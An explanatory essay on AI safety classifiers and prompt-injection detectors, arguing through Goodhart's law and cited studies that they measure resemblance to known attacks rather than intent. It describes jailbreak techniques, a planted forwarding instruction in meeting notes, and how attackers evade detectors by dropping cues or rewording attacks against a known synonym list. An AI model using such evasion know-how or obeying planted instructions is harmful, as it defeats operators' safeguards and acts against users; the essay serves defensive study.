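# When safety classifiers detect resemblance to known attacks instead of malicious intent

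## What does a safety classifier measure, and what should it measure?

A safety classifier is a model or rule that scores a text as malicious or harmless so that a system can block it or let it pass. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add classifiers as a layer of protection on top of training the model itself to refuse some requests. Engineers also call these classifiers detectors, guards or guardrails. Developers build most of them from example texts that people have labeled as attacks or as ordinary. The classifiers are meant to stop people who intend harm, but they measure something closer to how much a new text resembles the labeled examples, and many of their failures come from this difference.

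### The path of a message

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners should never be mixed. Before the question reaches the model, an input classifier scores it 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set a threshold of 0.5, above which the system blocks an input, so the question passes. The model writes an answer, and an output classifier scores it. If that score also stays below its threshold, the user gets the safety advice. If either score had been above its threshold, the user would have received a stock refusal.

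In *SoK*, a survey of safety guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a guard as a function that returns either "allow" or "block" for a prompt, a reply or the model's internal state. An attack on the whole system succeeds only if the guard returns "allow" and the model produces something harmful. A guard can miss an attack that the model then refuses, so Wang and colleagues count separately the share of attacks that get past the guard and the share that end in harmful output.

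Deployed systems vary in how they arrange their classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes safeguards from the AI company Anthropic, pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that checks the reply as it streams. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores each stretch of the reply together with the question, because some replies look harmless without the question. They also added a first stage, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a second classifier that uses more compute and makes the decision. The operator can set the first stage's threshold low because a flag there only sends the exchange on for a closer look.

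When a language model works as an agent, with access to tools such as email or a browser, a guard can score the documents, web pages and tool results the model takes in, as well as the user's messages. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven guards on commercial contracts, which a reviewing model receives from the other side of a negotiation. For most of the guards, they split the contracts into pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and flagged the whole contract if any piece scored above the threshold. A long document therefore gives a guard many chances to raise a false alarm.

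### Three things to catch

The word "malicious" covers at least three situations, and it means something different in each.

A harmful request asks outright for something the operator's rules forbid, such as working malware. Whether a request is malicious depends on what the sender means to do with the answer, and that depends a good deal on who is asking. In a 2026 account of the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign. The classes in between include activities such as penetration testing, where a specialist breaks into a system on the owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. This work differs from a crime in who does it and under what authorization, and the request may not mention either.

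A jailbreak is an input intended to make a model produce something its rules forbid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreaks as adversarial prompts for getting round a model's refusal training. Kumari, in the newspaper primer *Explained*, lists the common forms: a role-play in which the usual rules supposedly don't apply, a request in coded language, and a series of harmless questions that gradually leads to a forbidden one. In these cases, both the technique and the request are signs of malice, but they can occur separately. A novelist may want the same kind of role-play with nothing forbidden in it, and many harmful requests are made openly.

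A prompt injection is an instruction planted in the material a model reads, meant to redirect the model. It is indirect when the instruction is in a document, email or tool output. OpenAI also uses the term "direct" injection for a user's attempt to override the system operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the instruction itself may be ordinary. For example, users often ask assistants to forward files, but the same request on a web page is an attack because the user didn't make it.

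Whether a text is an injection can depend on what the user asked for. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of fifteen injection detectors, includes a check in which a language model receives both the user's request and the tool output, then decides whether the output is steering the assistant towards an action the user never mentioned. The detectors in the comparison don't receive the user's request.

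Datasets often combine these situations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) adds extraction attacks, which seek hidden information about the system, and labels all four families "malicious". A classifier trained on this mixture has to draw a single boundary around several different kinds of input.

### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a list of written patterns, either forbidden phrases or regular expressions, which are formulas that match a family of character strings. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that turn the matches into a threat score and block prompts above a threshold. The pattern rules in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for injection detectors, flag a prompt on any single match. Patterns are fast and anyone can inspect them, but a paraphrased attack gets past them. They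 can still compete with trained guards. A baseline of five regular expressions by Heimann and colleagues flagged 0.29% of their own 683 ordinary contracts and none of 510 public ones, and caught 22.2% of the contracts with planted instructions. None of the eleven trained guards beat it on both false alarms and detection.

Another kind of classifier compares each message with stored attacks. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. It flags a message if its list is too close to that of a known attack.

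Fine-tuned text classifiers are small language models that developers train further on labeled examples to estimate the probability that a text is malicious. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a much-tested example, has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, while the largest chatbots have many thousands of times as many. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), these classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do but raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about attacks.

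A developer can also use a general language model as a judge, giving it the text and asking for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model made for this, which takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts it with models such as Meta's Llama Guard, which have a built-in definition of "unsafe". Developers can change a judge's policy by editing a document, whereas they have to retrain a trained classifier. The judge is slower and costs more per message, so OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers before its internal version in domains such as biology and self-harm.

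The last kind is the activation probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal numerical states. While a model processes a text, it produces at each token a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise a single odd token could cause a whole exchange to be flagged. Google has added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

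A probe works on a model's activations, but these are the model's response to the same text that other classifiers use, and the probe's weights come from the same sort of labeled examples. A probe may get closer to what the sender meant in some cases, but access to the activations doesn't guarantee it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Take an invented classifier and 100 messages, of which 20 are malicious and 80 harmless. The classifier gives each a score, and the messages fall into four bands:

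| Score | Malicious messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 2 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the system blocks the top two bands. The detection rate, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raises the detection rate to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%. The operator can make this change without altering the classifier, so a detection rate is of little use without its false-positive rate.

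To compare classifiers independently of that choice, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random malicious input scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every malicious input scores higher than every harmless one. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one malicious and one harmless message. The malicious message is in a higher band in 1,372 pairs, and the two messages share a band in 184. Counting each tie as half a win gives 1,464 out of 1,600, an AUC of about 0.92.

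Real traffic is far less evenly mixed. If one message in a thousand is malicious, then among 100,000 messages the same classifier at the same threshold flags 75 malicious ones and 4,995 harmless ones, or about 67 harmless messages for every malicious one. Operators of large services therefore first decide what false positive rate they can accept, then set the threshold to meet it. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial.

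The threshold is partly a policy choice, so some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic, for example, describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block out of caution, and says it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Heimann and colleagues' tests on contracts show why several of these numbers are needed to evaluate a guard. At the vendors' default threshold of 0.5, guards flagged between 0% and 92.39% of the study's 683 ordinary contracts. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them because it hardly ever flagged anything. Its AUC, which in this study compares each contract containing a planted instruction with the same contract without it, was close to chance, at 0.513 on the 683 contracts and 0.493 on the public ones.

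### Intent, text and label

Developers want a safety classifier to detect malicious intent, meaning the sender's aim to cause harm or to make a system act against its user or operator. The classifier receives a text, and training rewards it for agreeing with the text's label. In most cases, that label records whether the text belongs to a known-attack set, a fixed collection of past attacks.

According to OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, people label thousands of examples for a traditional classifier as safe or unsafe under a written policy, but the classifier never receives the policy itself. Training can only pick up what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

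Texts are often labeled by dataset rather than individually. Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. After he merged two that overlapped, six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless texts. In those eleven, a text's source determines its label. For example, an email from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud, is labeled harmless without anyone having to consider its author's intent.

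Some developers generate training examples instead of collecting them. *Constitutional Classifiers* uses synthetic data based on a written description of permitted and forbidden content. This ties the labels more closely to a policy, but they are still labels on texts, and the range of generated examples limits what the classifier can learn from them.

How text and intent come apart is easy to see in a domestic case. Two people write to an assistant that manages a shared family calendar:

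- "Please keep Saturday's dinner from Anna, because we want to surprise her."
- "Please keep Saturday's dinner from Anna, because we want to leave her out."

The wording is nearly identical and the intentions are opposite. Now set the kind message beside another that has the same purpose:

- "Please keep Saturday's dinner from Anna, because we want to surprise her."
- "The birthday girl must not find out about the party."

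These two have no words in common. The message about the birthday girl shares the word "out" with the request to exclude Anna, so a detector that counted shared words would group it with the unkind message. A better detector could avoid this mistake, because the text in this example makes the intent clear to anyone who understands it. In other cases, even a careful reader can't determine the intent from the text alone.

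Resemblance to known attacks is still a reasonable thing to measure, because attackers reuse what has worked and people with ordinary purposes mostly write ordinary things. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from the policy. But it is hard to know how well resemblance substitutes for intent, because the usual test doesn't measure intent either. In most published results, the "malicious" label in a table like the one above means "taken from a collection of attacks", so a 99% detection rate mainly measures agreement with the people who made the collection.

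## In what sense is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to control something. It comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 might have explained some decline, but the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures that countries had chosen as targets.

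Goodhart's law comes from a paper that Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, presented at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes the paper's claim that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart calls it a throwaway line in a speech. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

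In a safety classifier, the regularity is that malicious messages tend to resemble earlier malicious messages. The classifier measures resemblance as a proxy for intent, which nobody can measure directly. The operator puts pressure on the regularity by using it to decide which messages get through.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. In the paper's basic setting, a "regulator" can't observe the goal, so it admits every case whose proxy value reaches a threshold. A chatbot's operator does much the same when it admits messages that a classifier rates as harmless enough. The goal is the message's actual harmlessness, and the proxy is the classifier's harmlessness rating (one minus the malice score).

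**Regressional.** Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. If the rating equals true harmlessness plus random noise, the messages with the best ratings owe part of them to accidents of wording, such as a polite greeting, and as a group they are less harmless than their ratings suggest. Recalibrating the ratings can correct the average, but the polite attack stays near the top of the list. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with independent, normally distributed goal and noise, the share of any rise in the proxy that reflects the goal is

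Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, 80% of each gain is real. Selection pays off less than expected, but it still pays off.

**Extremal** Goodhart can occur when selecting for an extreme proxy value leads to cases where the proxy's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to write replies that a safety classifier rates as harmless, and harmless replies in the classifier's training data tended to contain apologies. The chatbot may drift towards replies that are mostly apology, where the rating has little to do with harm. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency", because the classifier learned a simplification that was good enough for ordinary replies. They distinguish it from a "change in regime", in which the relationship itself changes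 at some boundary, as when wind exceeds the speed a gauge can register. A reply too long for the classifier to read in full would be a similar case. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

Gao and colleagues measured such a failure in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it, and optimised answers against the imitations. In one version they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score. The true score first rose and then fell, following

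R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in true score, α and β are constants fitted to the data, and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the chatbot's usual output. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Noise alone couldn't produce the fall under their assumptions, so Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to be mainly responsible.

In **causal** Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a common cause of the two, on a step between them, and on the proxy itself, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. Suppose many attackers copy from the same templates, so a certain phrase correlates with malice. If an operator strips that phrase from incoming messages, the classifier will rate the messages as safer, but the senders' intentions will be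 the same. Unlike the regressional and extremal effects, this effect can occur even when the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly.

In **adversarial** Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator selects on its goal plus an unrelated factor X, and the agent, knowing this, looks for cases in which its own payoff and X are both high. The regulator's selection then favors the agent. For a classifier, X is everything that makes a message look more harmless than it is, and an attacker gains by putting malicious content where X is large. The agent can also respond to an incentive that the regulator created. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.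 A filter likewise leads attackers to disguise messages that they previously had no reason to disguise.

### Training, tuning and attack

Training selects among possible classifiers by adjusting weights until the scores agree with the labels on the known-attack set. This produces regressional failure because some of the agreement comes from accidents of the sample. Training can also lead to extremal failure because it rewards any cue that predicts the labels in that set, whether or not the cue means the same thing elsewhere. Gao and colleagues found that training their reward models on more data led to better true scores and less of this kind of failure.

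A developer who builds twenty versions of a classifier and releases the one with the best benchmark score adds another round of regressional selection. If luck and real ability contribute equally to the variance between versions, a winner that scores four points above the average is really about two points better. The effect becomes causal when the developer also adds training examples written in the style of the benchmark. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking. The pupils may do better on two tests, but their result on one then becomes a poorer predictor of their result on the other. Similarly, training a classifier on the templates that public attack collections share could raise its scores on all of them while making those scores a poorer guide to its performance on live traffic.

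The attacker selects among messages and produces adversarial failure. This failure can also involve any of the other forms, because an attacker may look for texts far from the training data, exploit noise in the scores, or change a cue directly. Unlike training and tuning, the attacker responds to the finished classifier, so more careful work beforehand can't fully anticipate what the attacker will do.

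### When selection stops helping and when it does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

G is the goal, M the measure, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. They keep only the candidates with the highest M, make the cut stricter and stricter, and work out what happens to G among those that remain. They call the law weak if further selection becomes useless for the goal and strong if it becomes harmful. Most of their results assume that ξ is independent of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. The outcome depends heavily on the tail of ξ, meaning how common very large discrepancies are:

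| Goal | Discrepancy | Average goal as the cut gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | Normal | Keeps rising, although M and G become less and less correlated |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent of the goal | Rises, then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent of the goal | Rises, then falls back to the level without selection |
| Exponential | Power law, tending to be larger where the goal is low | Falls towards its minimum |

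Under a power law, very large discrepancies are rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve. Once the cut is strict enough, almost every candidate that passes has a large ξ, and those with a low G needed the largest ξ to pass. A passing candidate's average overshoot past the cut also grows in proportion to the discrepancy it needed. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula, with a cut at M = 3 and the tail they use in their plots, passing candidates with the worst goal value of 0 average 5 on the measure, and those with the best value of 1 average about 4.3. Among the candidates that pass, a higher measure therefore tends to go with a worse result.

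A measure that correlates highly with its goal in testing can still fail when selection is strict. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the discrepancy between measure and goal is heavy-tailed, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.9. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve instead, much stricter selection is safe.

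Selection can have far worse results when the discrepancy ξ depends on the goal G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which ξ averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, yet the average G of the selected candidates falls towards minus infinity as selection on M gets stricter. This happens because the tail of ξ is thickest where G is lowest, so extreme values of M come mostly from candidates with very low G. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's milder example, the average G shrinks roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cutoff for M and b sets how quickly the tail of ξ thins out. With b = 3, doubling a high cutoff reduces the average G to about a quarter of its previous value.

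A safety classifier probably has this kind of dependence. People with harmless messages gain little by making them look more harmless, while attackers gain a lot, so the discrepancy should be largest among the worst messages. It is uncertain how far the theorems carry over, because classifier scores usually can't exceed 1, so the limits at infinity don't apply literally, and Majka and El-Mhamdi say empirical work is still needed to determine how common heavy tails are in practice. The results do show that a good correlation on a test set can't by itself establish that stricter selection is safe.

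Both papers also fix the distribution of G and ξ in advance. Selection removes candidates from a given pool, and no one changes ξ after seeing M. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they did not consider a malicious player. An attacker who can try different wordings doesn't need large discrepancies to turn up by chance, so even a thin-tailed discrepancy in past data offers little reassurance.

Goodhart himself helped model the reaction in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). In the model, a statistician fits a linear prediction formula to honest data and publishes it. People then alter their own data to get a more favourable prediction, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. If the cost is quadratic and the same for every feature, each person changes a feature by w/c, where w is the feature's weight and c sets the cost. This moves the prediction by w²/c.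 A feature with three times the weight of another is therefore manipulated three times as much and causes nine times as much error. Applied to classifiers, this means that attackers have most reason to change the cues the classifier relies on most.

In this case everyone manipulates by the same amount, so Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician can correct the error by subtracting a constant from every prediction. But an operator who lowered a safety classifier's blocking threshold to catch disguised attacks would also block harmless senders who had disguised nothing.

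### A cue that stops working

An invented example shows the collapse in numbers. One message in 100 is malicious. A certain cue appears in 90% of malicious messages and in 1% of harmless ones, and the classifier flags every message that contains it. The attackers then notice and cut their use of the cue to 5%, while everyone else goes on writing as before. Per 100,000 messages:

| | Before | After |
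|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages flagged | 900 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Malicious messages not flagged | 100 | 950 |
| Harmless messages not flagged | 98,010 | 98,010 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Chance that an unflagged message is malicious | 0.10% | 0.96% |

Before the change, passing the filter lowered the chance that a message was malicious from 1% to 0.1%. After the change, it lowers the chance only to 0.96%, so passing is almost no evidence of good intent. The AUC drops from 0.945 to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

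The operator may not notice any of this. The false-positive rate is still 1%. The total number of flags falls from 1,890 to 1,040, which the operator could mistake for a decline in attacks. If the developer tests the classifier again on the old set of known attacks, it will still catch 90% of them.

The link between the cue and malicious intent can also reverse. If attackers avoid the cue until it appears in only 0.5% of their messages, compared with 1% of harmless ones, a flagged message is less likely to be malicious than one picked at random.

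### Overfitting, ordinary shift and adversarial examples

A classifier overfits when it fits peculiarities of its training sample and does worse on new data from the same source. Gao and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as a case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. Overfitting arises in training, and a developer can detect it by testing on examples held back from the same collection. The cue detector above would pass such a test, because 90% and 1% were the true rates when the developer built it. Unlimited data from the same period wouldn't have helped. Hennessy and Goodhart also distinguish overfitting from "Goodhart bias", their term for the error that manipulation adds to a formula fitted on honest data. The remedies overlap a little, because in their model the penalties on large weights that are usually used against overfitting also reduce Goodhart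 bias.

In ordinary distribution shift, the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Suppose the operator launches the product in a new country where the cue is a common turn of phrase, and the cue's frequency in harmless messages rises from 1% to 5%. The classifier still catches 90% of attacks, but only 15.4% of the messages it flags are now attacks. More harmless users have their messages flagged, and new data from that country could fix much of the problem. The guards that Heimann and colleagues tried on contracts flagged ordinary documents because of a similar shift. It was ordinary shift because the people who drafted those documents weren't reacting to any guard.

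Tiny-perturbation adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly, such as an image with a few altered pixels, so that a classifier gets them wrong while a person sees no difference. Gao and colleagues regard research on these examples as closely related to their own, and here too an attacker is working against the model. But a perturbed input stays close to the original, whereas an attacker who drops a cue may rewrite the whole message and keep only its purpose. A classifier could be stable under small changes to every known attack and still miss the rewritten one.

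### Does "Goodhart" add anything to "distribution shift"?

A skeptic could accept all this and still say that the name "Goodhart's law" is unnecessary. After attackers adapt, malicious messages have a different distribution from those in the training set, and machine learning already calls that distribution shift. This is correct as a description. Gao and colleagues explain extremal failure as a reward model leaving its training distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant also concede that their four categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed.

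The term "distribution shift" omits the cause of the shift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the data that an algorithm ω receives after release as D(ω), because using the algorithm changes its surroundings. A fixed test set T doesn't depend on ω. The new data in an ordinary shift doesn't either, so a developer can collect it and compare candidate classifiers on it. But when attackers adapt, the new data depends on which classifier was released. Attacks written to get past classifier A may be a poor test of classifier B, and if a developer retrains A on them, attackers will probe the retrained classifier in turn.

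El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. The measure they used to choose among 100,000 settings underestimated that influence. Its correlation with the true goal was 0.8, but the setting it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They don't present this toy example as strong evidence that the effect occurs in practice, and the simulated user adapts without hostile intent.

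The monetary history is more suggestive because it involved both kinds of shift. The oil shock could disturb the relationship between money and income under any definition of money, but the relationships that countries had chosen to act on seemed to fail worst. An operator could look for the same difference in a classifier by having it score traffic for a time without blocking anything, then turning blocking on. Ordinary shift would reduce the classifier's accuracy in both periods. If attackers are adapting to the classifier, most of the loss should come after blocking starts.

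## How do detectors that compare inputs with stored attacks work, and when does similarity mislead?

Detectors that compare each message with stored attacks classify it by resemblance alone, so they are the easiest place to study how harmless messages can resemble attacks and malicious ones can fail to.

### From stored attack to score

The developer first collects attacks, for example from public datasets, forums and its own tests. An embedding model then turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) compares three such models, which produce lists of 384, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers, however long the text is.

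When a message arrives, the same model embeds it, and the detector compares the result with every stored embedding. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, which gives 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and lists at right angles have a similarity of 0.

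The detector scores a message by its highest similarity to any stored attack and flags the message if that score is above a threshold. When someone finds a new attack, the operator embeds it and adds it to the store.

Because the score is a maximum, adding a stored attack can raise a message's score but never lower it. With a fixed threshold, each addition can therefore increase the detection rate and the false-positive rate but can't reduce either. If each of 10,000 stored attacks matched one in 100,000 harmless messages, and no message matched more than one attack, together they would block a tenth of harmless traffic.

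Matching is still useful. It needs one embedding and one database search per message, which usually takes much less computation than running a large model to classify the message. An exact copy of a stored attack scores 1, so a jailbreak that thousands of people copy from a forum stops working as soon as the operator stores it. Close rewordings often score high too. The operator can also look up which stored attack caused a flag, which helps when a user complains.

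These detectors are quick to update because adding an attack to the stored set doesn't require retraining. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested five ways of updating a defence after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, including one based on embeddings. Several substantially reduced the success of further attacks of the same kind, and they tended to work better with more examples.

### What makes two embeddings close

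An embedding model learns which texts count as similar from pairs that its training data treats as related. *Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which argues that embeddings neglect implied meaning, describes the main sources of these pairs: sentences rated by people for similarity, sentences where one follows from the other, and search queries matched with relevant passages. It argues that these pairs mostly reward shared wording, shared topic or literal equivalence. Few require the model to work out what a speaker is trying to achieve.

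Training on search data causes a particular problem for a detector because it places a question about a text close to the text itself, as a search engine requires. If the text is an attack, a harmless question about it may end up close to the attack.

Sun and colleagues ran a pilot study comparing modern embeddings with a "bag of tokens", a simple record of which words and word pieces a text contains. The embeddings did much better on standard classification tasks, but only slightly better on average across seven datasets about implied meaning, speakers' attitudes and social meaning. This gives some reason to doubt that a model good at matching topics will also be good at matching purposes. However, the study didn't measure attacks on chatbots, and a small average improvement doesn't prove that embeddings carry no information about intent.

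Attacks are also harder to detect in long documents, because one embedding has to represent the whole text. A single planted sentence may barely change the embedding of a ten-page document. The operator can embed the document in short pieces instead, but this causes more false alarms.

### Three messages and one threshold

Suppose a store contains a jailbreak that asks the chatbot to play a character without rules. The threshold is 0.80, and three messages arrive. The similarities are invented:

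- Someone sends a paraphrase of the stored jailbreak, which scores 0.88.
- A teacher preparing a lesson on online safety describes the same jailbreak and asks why it works on chatbots. The question scores 0.84.
- A user asks for a summary of some meeting notes, in which an outsider has planted a line asking for a copy to go to an unfamiliar address. The line scores 0.31.

At 0.80, the detector catches the paraphrase, blocks the teacher and lets the planted instruction through. Moving the threshold gives these results:

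| Threshold | Paraphrase (0.88) | Teacher's question (0.84) | Planted instruction (0.31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.31 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| From 0.31 to just under 0.84 | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| From 0.84 to just under 0.88 | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| 0.88 or higher | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No threshold can catch both attacks and let the teacher's message through, because catching both requires a threshold below 0.31 and letting the teacher through requires one of at least 0.84. The teacher's harmless message scores higher than one attack and lower than the other, so the AUC on these three messages is 0.5, the same as guessing.

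The operator could add the planted line to the store. An identical line would then score 1, but so would a user's own request in the same words. Storing more attacks helps detect the paraphrase and similar wordings, but it does little against an attack that looks like ordinary work, because the new entry also matches the ordinary work.

### How well embeddings separate attacks from ordinary messages

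Ayub and Majumdar made an early attempt to measure this. They combined six public datasets into 467,057 distinct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, then trained detectors on a random 80% and tested them on the rest. The best detector, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.764. They also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found no clear separation between malicious and harmless prompts. The plots are weak evidence, because in the simplest of them the two dimensions kept only about a quarter of the variation. The AUC is stronger evidence, because it was modest even though most of the test prompts had the same origin as the training prompts, with nearly 97% of the prompts they collected coming from a single dataset.

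This was a trained classifier that took embeddings as input, so it tests the information in the embeddings more than the matching rule. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024) got better results with another trained classifier, a random forest that used embeddings made for search. It beat publicly available detectors, with one exception on one test set, so embeddings can evidently support a competitive detector on some collections of attacks.

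Many of these studies report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are malicious) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the detector catches every attack without a false alarm and 0 when it catches none, but the score can change if harmless prompts are the class to find. For one rival detector, Ayub and Majumdar report an AUC of 0.500, a precision of 0.762 and a recall of 0.988. If attacks were the class to find, that precision and recall would mean the detector flagged fewer than one in ten harmless prompts in this dataset, and its AUC would have to be at least 0.89. Since 0.762 is close to the share of harmless prompts in the data, the precision and recall were probably calculated with harmless prompts as the class to find. This makes Ayub and Majumdar's F1 comparison with rival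 detectors doubtful.

Detectors of this kind tend to catch fewer new attacks than known ones. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) trained random forests on the embeddings of 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless texts, then tested them on 269 well-known jailbreaks and 577 new variants that a group of language models had generated. The thresholds were strict enough to keep precision above 0.99. With OpenAI's ada-2 embeddings, F1 was 0.85 on the known jailbreaks and 0.67 on the new ones. At that precision, the detection rate fell from about three quarters to about half.

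The fall didn't occur with every representation. F1 went from 0.76 to 0.74 with a smaller open embedding model, and rose from 0.20 to 0.41 with simple word statistics. How far new attacks are from old ones apparently depends on the representation. The experiment also hardly tests for cases like the teacher's, because its harmless messages were plain factual questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks.

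Jaiswal and colleagues tested a store of attack embeddings in front of six small open models, sending 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts to each. About 25–30% of the attacks still worked on the larger models, so the store must have missed at least that many. The store did better than keyword filtering but worse than having a second model check each reply. It is unclear how much the store helped, because the tests without a defence used different, simpler prompts.

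### Stored phrases and an attacker who knows them

Jaiswal and colleagues tested a fixed set of prompts, and no published study seems to have tested a plain store of attack embeddings against an attacker who adapts to it. The nearest evidence comes from two other kinds of system. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) reports an attack that misled safeguards built on various embedding models, and an adjustment to the embeddings that defended against it.

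The other system, a detector in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares words instead of embeddings. It uses a method that biologists developed to find related stretches of DNA or protein. It lines up each input with 187 stored attack phrases, adds points for identical words, adds fewer for listed synonyms, and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. On a public dataset, the method raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no new false alarms among 56 harmless prompts. On 339 harmless prompts chosen because they contain words typical of attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. Requests for the instructions to a chemistry demonstration, for example, caused false alarms because asking to see "instructions" resembles an attempt to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions.

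The detector's developer then reworded 20 attacks with knowledge of its synonym list. The detector had caught 19 of the originals but caught none of the reworded versions. This shows that a matching rule can fail completely when the attacker knows which similarities it checks. However, this was a small test of one round of rewording, and an embedding would probably recognise some synonyms that a hand-written list omits.

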